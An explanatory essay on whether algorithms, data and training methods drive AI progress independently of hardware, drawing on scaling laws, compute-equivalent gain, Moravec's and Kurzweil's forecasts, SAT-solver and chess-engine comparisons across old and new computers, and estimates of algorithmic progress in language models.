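# Whether algorithms, data and training methods drive AI progress independently of hardware

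## What it means for software to matter independently of hardware

Present-day AI systems are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers usually trace their improvement to three inputs: computing power ("compute"), algorithms and data. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) lists these three, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on experts from more than 30 countries. Compute comes from chips, which somebody has to design, manufacture, power and pay for. Algorithms and data don't have to be manufactured, and anyone who has the idea or the file can copy it at almost no cost.

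AI progress might stall if chips, electricity or money ran short, or if restrictions on chips were used to slow it down. That depends on how much of the progress comes from software, and on whether software improvements themselves depend on growing compute.

### Training, loss and scaling laws

Most current systems are neural networks, which use large sets of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly to improve the outputs. All of this is arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues.

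Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the longest, a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then trains the model further, for example on people's preferences between answers, or on mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check. A finished model uses inference compute for every answer it produces, and "reasoning" models use much more because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers also need experiment compute for research runs that test ideas and never become a product. Bengio and colleagues report that research and development accounts for most of AI companies' compute spending.

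The standard yardstick for pre-training is the loss, a model's average error in predicting text, so lower is better. Loss falls with training compute in a regular way, and a formula fitted to that regularity is a scaling law. A common form is

L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, since text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a series of small models of a modern design, set E at 1.9 and found α to be 0.093. With that exponent, ten times more compute removes about 19% of whatever loss remains above the floor. Returns of this kind are steady but expensive, which is why a recipe that reaches the same loss with less compute is worth a lot. Scaling laws are patterns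 in past measurements and could break at larger scales. They also predict loss, and a lower loss need not make a model more useful to anybody in the same proportion.

### Better chips and bigger budgets

Training compute grows for two reasons that people often conflate. Hardware progress gives developers more FLOP per dollar, and developers also spend more, on more chips and longer runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 1.3× a year for the improvement in FLOP per dollar, while Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5× a year. If both figures are roughly right, better chips account for a factor of 1.3, and larger budgets account for most of the remaining factor of almost 4.

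So "computing power stops growing" could describe different events. If budgets stopped growing while chips kept improving, training compute would still grow by something like 30% a year. If chips stopped improving while budgets kept rising, growth would stay fast for as long as investors were willing to pay for it. Training compute already grew much faster than chips improved in the 2010s. The compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, as Hernandez and Brown recount, while Moore's law (the old trend of denser and cheaper chips) would have given an 11-fold increase from 2012 to 2019.

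Prices also make software's contribution harder to isolate. Entrants in DAWNBench, a public contest to train an image classifier to a set accuracy as cheaply as possible, cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown counted the FLOP needed for the same accuracy and found that it fell by a factor of only about 10. Cheaper cloud computing, better chips and fuller use of each chip all helped to lower the cost. A fall in the dollar cost of training is therefore weak evidence about algorithms, and studies of software progress mostly count FLOP.

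### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes software progress on its *AI software progress* page as improvements in algorithms, data quality and training techniques that let a model reach the same capability with less computation. Many sources call all of this "algorithmic progress". Strictly, the term covers only gains from architectures (the layout of the network), optimisers (the rules that adjust its parameters) and training recipes. Anson Ho, in his Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), thinks the broad usage is probably a misnomer, since better data may explain much of the gain.

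Hernandez and Brown measured software progress by holding performance fixed and counting the FLOP needed to reach it. Their benchmark was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019, later designs could match it with 44 times fewer FLOP. This method avoids comparing gains in test scores, which is awkward because going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is a much greater feat than going from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points. For a classic problem such as sorting a list, computer scientists compare methods by how fast the number of operations grows as the list gets longer. That doesn't work for neural networks, because they give approximate answers to problems whose difficulty nobody can state as precisely.

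Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the same idea to define a general unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, then apply the improvement, keeping C the same, and measure again. Next they estimate C′, the training compute the unimproved method would have needed to reach the new score. The gain is C′/C.

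If an old recipe needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and a new recipe needs 2.5 × 10²³, the compute-equivalent gain is 4. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new recipe is equivalent to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old one. If the compute needed for a fixed score halves every year, effective compute doubles every year, as Erdil and Besiroglu explain in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022).

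The example assumes, though, that the gain is the same at a higher score. The 4 came from comparing the recipes at the score the old one reaches with 10²⁴ FLOP. The new recipe reaches a higher score with 10²⁴ FLOP, and the old recipe would need exactly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match it only if the gain is still 4 at that score. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The 4 in the example is the value of f(C) at C = 10²⁴ FLOP.

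If f is constant, the simple multiplication is right. But suppose f grows slowly, for example as the fifth root of compute, so that f(C) = 4 × (C/10²⁴)^0.2. The gain at 10²⁴ FLOP is still 4, so measuring it only there would not reveal the growth. The old recipe would need about 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match the new recipe's run of 10²⁴, rather than the 4 × 10²⁴ that simple multiplication gives. The discrepancy widens as runs get larger.

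### Three questions in one word

The claim that software drives progress "independently" of hardware could mean three things, and people often cite evidence for one as if it settled the others.

1. Does better software raise capability when compute stays fixed?
2. Is the gain the same at every level of compute?
3. Could researchers have found the improvement without growing compute?

There is little dispute that better software can improve models when compute is held fixed. Epoch AI's Ho compares two OpenAI language models trained with about the same compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and the much later gpt-oss-20b. The later model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge. Bengio and colleagues note that GPT-5 likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 and still beats it on a range of tests. These comparisons show that the same amount of training compute now produces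 a more capable model. They do not isolate the reason, and they count only the compute spent on the model itself. If a newer model learned partly from a larger model's outputs, some of the compute behind its score was spent training the larger model. The rate of improvement is much less certain, with most estimates at several-fold per year and very wide margins of error.

If a software gain is the same at every scale, software and hardware are separate factors that can be multiplied, as Hernandez and Brown did. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain changes with training compute. The paper on *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives a hypothetical example: an innovation might save a factor of 2 on a model with 10⁵ parameters and a factor of 10 on one with 10¹⁵. A developer who keeps the same algorithm and only trains bigger models will then record rising "software"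 gains every year without anyone inventing anything, and the gains will stop rising when the scaling stops. Sanderson and colleagues, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), judged that the most impactful advances they examined tend to be compute-dependent.

How an improvement was developed is a separate question from what effect it has. New methods come from experiments, and experiments use chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He concluded that half of them could still have appeared if compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. But this count gives minor adjustments and major redesigns equal weight, and the half that needed more compute could account for most of the benefit. Gundlach and colleagues also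 warn that an algorithm that does badly in small trials might do very well in large ones, and researchers confined to small trials would discard it.

A hypothetical case shows how much the three answers can differ. A laboratory's largest training runs keep breaking down after several weeks. Its engineers run a hundred large experiments and trace the fault to how one layer of the network scales its numbers. Small models have the same flaw, but it only slows their learning, and nobody has noticed because every small model has it. The repair cuts the compute needed to reach a given score to a third, at both 10¹⁹ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

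After the laboratory publishes the repair, a student with a single graphics card gets the full factor of 3. The repair therefore raises capability at fixed compute, and the gain is the same at every scale. But no one would have looked for it without very large runs. The gain would have lasted even if compute had stopped growing the day after publication, but it would never have been made if compute had stopped growing ten years earlier.

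In real cases, an idea can instead take little compute to think of but be useful only in large models. Epoch AI's Ho suggests that training on human feedback and training for reasoning are examples. Both ideas could have come from work on small models, but both would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2. Their value became clear only once there were much larger models to try them on. It is hard to say whether such a discovery "needed" compute, because having the idea did not but learning that it worked did.

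### What the efficiency measure misses

Compute-equivalent gain is a rough measure even when all the numbers are right, partly because it depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues studied InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. They estimated a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction-following, more than 130 on some other language tests, and none on many others. No single multiplier describes that change, and the largest would badly overstate it, because extra pre-training compute tends to help with nearly everything.

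A measure that covers only training can also count compute as saved when it has only moved elsewhere. One method in the same survey has the model write 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and uses a second model, a verifier, to pick the best. The gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce. Whether the method reduces the need for hardware depends on how many answers people want.

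Effective compute also does not distinguish between reaching existing capabilities with less compute and reaching new ones, as *GATE* acknowledges. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model, is an example. Suppose the largest model anyone has trained took 10²⁵ FLOP. A distilled copy may come close to its performance with a small fraction of that compute, which looks like an enormous efficiency gain. Multiplying 10²⁵ FLOP by that gain would wrongly predict a model far beyond the original, since the copy has no better teacher to learn from. *GATE* still defends effective compute as a useful abstraction and notes that major AI laboratories plan with it. The abstraction seems reasonable for comparing two ordinary training recipes of similar size.

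Gundlach and colleagues list other software improvements that a count of FLOP saved would mostly or entirely miss. FlashAttention, a way of organising one of the main calculations in a language model, cuts running time and energy without changing the number of operations. Some changes to a network's internal scaling save few FLOP but keep training stable. Methods for splitting a model across many chips make large training runs feasible.

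The most serious gap concerns abilities that the old method could not reach with any amount of compute. Suppose the old recipe levels off at a score of 60% and the new one reaches 80%. Then there is no C′ to put in the ratio, and the gain is undefined. Milder versions of this occur. Language models improved abruptly at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, which Bengio and colleagues cite as an example of a capability that did not arrive gradually with size. Hernandez and Brown thought new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they had measured. Their series could begin only in 2012, when AlexNet had already been built, so it measures how much less compute that level of image recognition needed afterwards and leaves out the progress made in first reaching it.

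## The argument that hardware is enough, and tests on older programs

Decades before anyone calculated a compute-equivalent gain, some forecasters argued that the trend in hardware was enough to date the arrival of human-level AI. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published an early paper on the subject, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), and a fuller argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The argument has three premises:

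1. The price of computing falls at a predictable rate.
2. Researchers can estimate the computing power of the human brain.
3. Once that much power is affordable, machines with human abilities will follow.

By Moravec's account, a given sum bought a million times more computation in 1980 than in 1940. Computers doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Engineers warned in the mid-1970s that miniaturisation was close to its limits, but chip progress sped up.

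Moravec's estimate for the brain starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. He expected home computers to have that much power before 2030.

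This estimate depends on software. The figure of 100 instructions describes the vision programs of the time, and a program that needed only 10 would lower the estimate for the whole brain tenfold. Moravec also assumed very efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons without modeling each neuron in detail. (Ajeya Cotra's much later forecast also starts from the brain but allows separately for better algorithms.) As a check, he calculated that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the brain's power when it played chess. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about the same fraction of his brainpower to the game. But he offered no independent evidence for Kasparov's fraction, so the agreement between the two figures is only weak support for his estimate.

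Moravec's estimate is also for running a mind, so even if it were correct, it would not show how much compute is needed to train one. He expected factories to train robots on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots. If an instruction is roughly one FLOP, a machine matching his estimate for the brain would need about 32,000 years to do the 10²⁶ FLOP of a recent large training run, and his factory machine would need about 32 years.

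Moravec used the history of AI to argue that the ability of programs rises with computing power. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs kept running at about a million instructions per second because budgets were tight, more groups shared the money, and researchers moved to cheaper machines. After 1990 the power available to a single program doubled every year, reaching 500 million instructions per second by 1998, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. He thought AI had disappointed people because its researchers had spent thirty years using computers with the computing power of an insect.

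Methods changed over the same years, though. Moravec reported that the best programs on the slowest machines were finely hand-crafted, while programs on faster ones did better by learning from examples. A speech recogniser from 1992 learned from hundreds of hours of recordings. Computing power, methods and data improved together, so his history doesn't show how much each contributed.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, apparently wrote *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which bears his initials. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also believed that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec answered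 researchers who thought hardware was already sufficient. He wrote that their view could seem plausible for reasoning but not for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second, more than any computer had yet been able to handle. This is a good argument that some tasks need a minimum of computing power, but it doesn't show that the minimum is enough to perform them.

### Grind, insight and Kurzweil's predictions

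Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur, made a broader version of the hardware argument in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book is one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), a paper on how much to trust AI forecasts.

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish between achievements that require "grind", where people can be confident that applying work and resources will be enough, and achievements that require "insight", where somebody has to have a new and unexpected idea. They treat the distinction as one of degree. Their extreme example of grind is Moore's law, because the efforts of many engineers average out to fairly steady growth. Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved mathematical conjecture, and they ask how anyone would predict when it will be proved.

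They write that most predictions based on Moore's law assume that grind is enough for AI. If AI also needs insights, the margins of error become much wider. A model of the grind alone is therefore useful only if there is a good case that no insight is needed. They think that very few forecasts, such as those about whole brain emulation (scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer), make that case convincingly.

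An expert who says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain power can use Moore's law to predict the year. Moore's law is a well-tested trend, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that the claim that this much power will lead to AI is still the expert's own judgement. They had reason to distrust such judgements. In a collection of 95 predicted dates for AI made between 1950 and 2012, the experts' dates were spread about as widely as everyone else's, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years, excluding dates after 2100. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when they were made. Experts do best when they get quick feedback, and they get almost none when predicting machines that are decades away.

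The opposite assumption, that good ideas could make up for weak machines, had also failed. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who included McCarthy, hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and abstraction. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, had 73,728 bits of memory. Armstrong and colleagues observe that anyone who expected AI on such machines was assuming most of the brain's processing was wasted.

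They also propose a test, called a counterfactual resiliency check, for trends that people extrapolate without understanding the cause. The tester imagines that history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the trend would still have held. If a small change would break it, the trend depends on a hidden assumption or conflicts with what historians and scientists believe.

Moore's law passes the check, because they found it hard to imagine a plausible history in which technological civilisation survived but computing did not keep growing exponentially. They did find one possible hidden assumption, a free market, because some people argue that Soviet computers did not follow the law.

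Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns" fails in its intended scope, which includes the evolution of life and technology as well as computing. A meteor impact or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years or more, and a second, deadlier Black Death could have brought down the European nations before the Renaissance. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the law is best seen as a literary device. If limited to recent computing, it does about as well as Moore's law.

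Passing this check is weak evidence. Armstrong and colleagues admit that there is no consensus on why Moore's law works, and that this makes it harder to imagine what could end it. The check also tests only the trend in computing, not the disputed claim that AI follows from it.

Kurzweil's book also made predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues split into 172 statements. Nine volunteers judged them in a random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. One volunteer judged all 172 and the others judged fewer, making 531 judgements in total. They rated 27% "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and could not classify the other 11%. The success rate was 42%, or 48% excluding the unclassified judgements. A separate group of volunteers, working without random ordering, was harsher and rated 57% false or weakly false. Assessments that Kurzweil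 commissioned rated 102 of 108 predictions correct in one count and 127 of 147 in another.

Armstrong and colleagues find 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific, though they acknowledge that it is hard to judge in hindsight how obvious a prediction was. They think the result supports Kurzweil's model of exponential trends in computing more than his own judgement. The result is very little evidence about whether hardware is enough for AI. For example, Kurzweil predicted that people would combine idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. That could come true without anyone knowing how to write a program that thinks. The paper can show that the hardware argument has an unsupported step, but it doesn't measure algorithmic gains, so it can't show how much improvements in software contribute.

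### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher, made the strongest later case for compute in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a task into their programs, which helps for a while, but that general methods that can use more and more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually do better. Deep Blue fits this pattern. It examined 200 million positions a second, and according to Moravec, its designers did not try to make it think like a human player, as the designers of some less successful programs had.

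One reply is that search and learning are algorithms, which people had to invent and improve. Sutton was comparing software that makes good use of growing compute with software that doesn't, and the success of the first kind does not show that software matters little. Moravec emphasized computing power, but he also credited progress in computer chess to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endgames, and careful tuning of how programs score a position.

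Sutton's defenders can answer that the important general methods are few and old, and that for decades researchers mostly lacked the compute to use them. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Katja Grace, 2013) quotes an email in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the type of network used in AlexNet, explains AlexNet's 2012 victory in much this way. He wrote that the method was already well established, and that a very efficient implementation on graphics chips made the difference, because it let the team train a model in about a week on one machine and spend eight months trying out tricks. But the implementation and the tricks were software too. AlexNet therefore shows that an old method can be held back for years by a lack of hardware, and also that the new hardware needed new software to be useful.

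*Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post about chess programs, attributes to Sutton the stronger claim that growth in computation brings gains of orders of magnitude, while clever algorithms bring a factor of two or less. His argument doesn't need a claim that strong, but people can test this one by running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones.

### Progress in six areas of computing

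Grace, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected competition results, rating lists and published records instead of running programs herself. They covered six areas: logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Where competitors had used the same hardware in different years, improvement had to come from software. Elsewhere she subtracted a rough estimate of hardware's share from the total improvement. She concluded that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware in many of these areas.

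Grace's most detailed data come from competitions in Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. Solving a SAT problem means finding out whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Grace looked at 189 cases in which a problem had appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. On average, the best solving time fell by 19% a year. It fell by 9% a year for problems that had first taken less than a second, and by 24% for those that had taken more than 100 seconds.

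Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. (The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each will win.) Hardware seems to account for about half of that gain, but Grace calls the estimates very noisy. For factoring, she could not separate the contribution of hardware from that of better algorithms.

Some of the larger gains come from examples that people picked because progress had been fast. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, compiled a set of problems to illustrate improvements in solvers. The time to solve one problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a factor of about 16,000. The gain in the competitions was 19% a year. For one type of linear programming, a standard optimisation method, Grace cites a 3,300-fold gain from algorithms and a 1,600-fold gain from hardware over the same period. She warns that many such figures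 are probably optimistic and puts more trust in competitions, because their organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results.

### Old solvers and new solvers

Grace suggested that somebody should collect historical programs and run them on modern hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, and also ran modern programs on an old machine. Their old computer was a 1999 Pentium III and their new one a 2019 Xeon server. They chose three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and gave each solver up to 900 seconds on each of 200 problems. The average numbers of problems solved were:

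| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers (1996–2003) | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers (2016–2019) | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer therefore did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. When Fichte and colleagues instead counted every problem that at least one solver in a team solved, the two combinations tied at 124. They conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

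The table also shows how much hardware and software depend on each other. Changing only the computer adds 27 solved problems, and changing only the solvers adds 41. If the gains added up, changing both would add 68, but it adds 138. About half of the improvement therefore appears only when new software runs on new hardware. This estimate is only suggestive, because the number of problems solved within a time limit depends on how many happened to need slightly more time than the limit before the change.

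Solvers differed widely in how much they gained from the faster computer. Grasp, from 1996, went from 73 problems to 76, so twenty years of hardware progress barely helped it. Siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. Sutton's point holds here, since a program that can't use more compute falls behind, but whether it can depends on the program. Hardware can also influence which algorithms succeed. MapleSat19, winner of a 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer, but on the old one it solved only 77, fewer than either of the other modern solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern machines.

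Fichte and colleagues chose problems that old solvers had some chance of solving, and they caution that other problems might give different results. They also excluded solvers that use many processors at once, because the old machine could not run them properly. Using many processors is one of the main ways newer computers are faster, so the comparison probably understates hardware's contribution.

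### Chess engines across the decades

The chess tests come from a series of posts by one author. *Measuring hardware overhang* takes Stockfish 8, one of the strongest engines of its time, and limits how many positions it may examine, to imitate a slower computer. It estimates that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, from 2021, revises that date to 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, using records of how fast Stockfish runs on real old processors instead of general measures of processor speed. The engines actually available reached that level on ordinary computers only in about 2006, so modern software would have saved roughly nine years of waiting for better hardware, or the cost of a supercomputer.

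The benefit of more hardware depends heavily on how much a chess engine already has. Halving the number of positions Stockfish 8 searched per move from 17.5 million to 8.7 million lowered its rating by 14 Elo points, while halving it from about 8,500 to 4,300 lowered the rating by 335. A percentage split between hardware and software in chess therefore holds only for a particular range of computing power.

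*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, also from 2021, reports the opposite test. The author first tried Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish. He could not measure the gap from those results, so he compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times more compute to match the newer one, a software gain of five doublings. Good desktop processors became about 8 times faster over the same period, a gain of three doublings.

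In Elo points, the split between hardware and algorithms is less clear. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times more compute gained it 189 points. The gap between the two versions is 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, so the extra compute closes about half the gap by the first measure and 30% by the second. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the author had not checked whether the result holds for longer ones. Even so, a 32-fold gain in eight years is hard to reconcile with the claim that clever algorithms are worth a factor of two.

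The result of such a test depends on which computer is used. Running the new engine on the old computer measures how much better people have become at the problem the old programmers faced. Running the old engine on the new computer also measures how well newer software suits faster machines, which the old programmers had no reason to prepare for. In the SAT tests, new solvers solved 41 more problems than old ones on the 1999 computer and 111 more on the 2019 computer. Nobody ran both tests on the same pair of chess engines, so it isn't clear how much of the factor of 32 comes from better ideas and how much from adaptation to faster processors.

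### How far these programs resemble trained models

Unlike the systems that now dominate AI, SAT solvers and older chess engines follow rules written by people, and nearly all their compute goes into solving a problem or choosing a move. A 32-fold saving in chess is therefore closer to a saving in inference compute than in training compute. These programs also have no equivalent of a large training set, which is a separate input for a trained model. Grace cites studies of speech recognition in which the error rate fell by a similar amount each time the training data grew by the same factor.

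Her finding that algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware is not based on machine learning either. In that field she mostly recorded accuracy without separating out hardware, and she found that gains diminished steeply in percentage terms, though progress on some vision tasks had recently been faster. AI Impacts, a research group that later republished her findings, added that by 2017 observers generally saw much faster progress in machine learning.

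*Measuring hardware overhang* reports that Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, needs about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a slow processor. Some older machines could not run a large network at all. Gains from neural networks might therefore carry over to older hardware less well than gains from hand-written search.

Stockfish has since become a mixture of the two. According to a comment under *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the engine gained a neural network for judging positions in about version 12. If so, Stockfish 13's advantage over Stockfish 3 came partly from training done before the test games. The factor of 32 counts only the compute the engines used while playing, not the compute used to train the network.

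## Estimates of software progress from published models

Training old and new neural networks side by side at many sizes costs far more than rerunning old chess engines on new computers, so most estimates of software progress in machine learning rely on models that developers have already published. Researchers collect each model's training compute, release date and score on some measure of capability. They can then choose a fixed score and track how the least compute that reaches it falls over time, or fit a formula that relates capability to compute and date. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls these approaches "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics".

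### Tracking the least compute that reaches a score

Hernandez and Brown got their 44-fold figure by comparing how much compute popular image classifiers needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They trained each network from existing code until it reached that level. They calculated its training compute by multiplying the FLOP needed to process one training image, the number of images in the training set, and the number of passes through the set. They then looked only at the networks that had set a new record for low compute. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, a ShuffleNet model from 2018 needed 25 times less, and EfficientNet needed 44 times less in 2019. A line through these records shows the compute requirement halving about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7× a year.

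Two seemingly minor choices, the learning rate schedule and the length of AlexNet's training, changed the result considerably. The learning rate controls how far each training step adjusts the parameters. The original schedule lowered it in sudden drops, and many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the first drop. Smoothing the schedule often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

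The result also depends on the task and the target score. For a more demanding level of image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed halved every 17 months, close to their main result. In machine translation, it fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. The choice of score can mislead, according to Epoch AI's summary of *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Newer designs appear to save little when older ones can reach an easy score with modestly more compute, but the saving looks enormous when the score is so hard that older designs might need almost unlimited compute. The estimated pace can differ about tenfold between an easy score and a hard one.

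Anson Ho also argues in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) that the estimated rate of progress depends on what researchers measure. Language models' errors in predicting text have fallen fairly steadily, but the length of text they can handle at once has followed a different path.

Holding the score fixed also requires several models with nearly the same capability and known training compute, and few exist. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. As Epoch AI's Ho points out, a trend line through those two models alone would imply that the compute needed for that score falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, every year.

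### Fitting one formula to many models

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to about a hundred image classifiers at once, which removed the need to choose a single score. They estimated that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 2.5× a year. Their 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

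Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the approach to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They used the models' loss on two collections of Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They started from a scaling law that has separate terms for model size and data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is again the loss and E its floor. N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the measurements.

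To add software progress, Ho and colleagues replaced the real number of parameters and the real amount of data with "effective" amounts that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

Y is the model's publication date, Y₀ is a reference date, and g and h are yearly growth rates. Suppose a 2016 model and a 2020 model have the same number of parameters and amount of training text, but the later one has a lower loss. The formula can account for the difference only through g and h, because nothing else in it changes with time.

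Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If effective parameters grow at an annual rate g and effective data at a rate h, effective compute grows at the rate g + h and doubles every ln 2 / (g + h) years. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

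Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Their preferred version, which drops E because the data were insufficient to estimate it reliably, gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. The ten best versions together gave 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6. The usual summary is that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months, a gain of roughly 3× a year. Epoch AI's Ho reports that a later calculation with updated data gave the same central estimate of 3× but a wider interval, from 1.5× to 64×.

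The sum of g and h is much more certain than either rate alone, because when the fitted value of one rises, the other falls. Neither rate differs reliably from zero, so the results can't show whether newer models make better use of their parameters or of their data. They also can't separate better use of data from improvements in the data itself, which may be a large hidden cause of the gains.

If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, software improvements were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. No pair of models in their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and the formula assumes that an improvement helps small and large models equally. As a more direct check, they looked for later models that matched three well-known ones with less compute. The compute needed halved about every 15 months for Megatron-LM's level of performance,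 every 6 months for GPT-2's and every 7 months for Gopher's. These figures support a gain of a few times a year over short periods, but they don't test the 22,000-fold total.

### Dividing the credit between compute and software

A halving time gives the speed of software progress but not its share of the total improvement. That share is hard to calculate because the benefit of better software depends on how much compute is available, and vice versa. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A factor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the result when the factors are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

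In SAT-solver tests by Fichte and colleagues, changing both the computer and the solvers raised the average number of solved problems from 53 to 191. Switching to the new computer first adds 27 problems, and switching to the new solvers then adds 111. In the reverse order, the solvers add 41 and the computer adds 97. Averaging the two orders attributes 62 problems (45% of the improvement) to hardware and 76 (55%) to software.

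For pairs of well-known language models, Ho and colleagues divided the improvement predicted by their formula among four factors: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, the two kinds of scaling account for 81% of the predicted improvement and the two kinds of software progress for 19%. Across all the pairs, they summarise the split as 60–95% from scaling compute and data and 5–40% from algorithms. For image classifiers, Epoch AI attributes about 45% of the improvement to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data.

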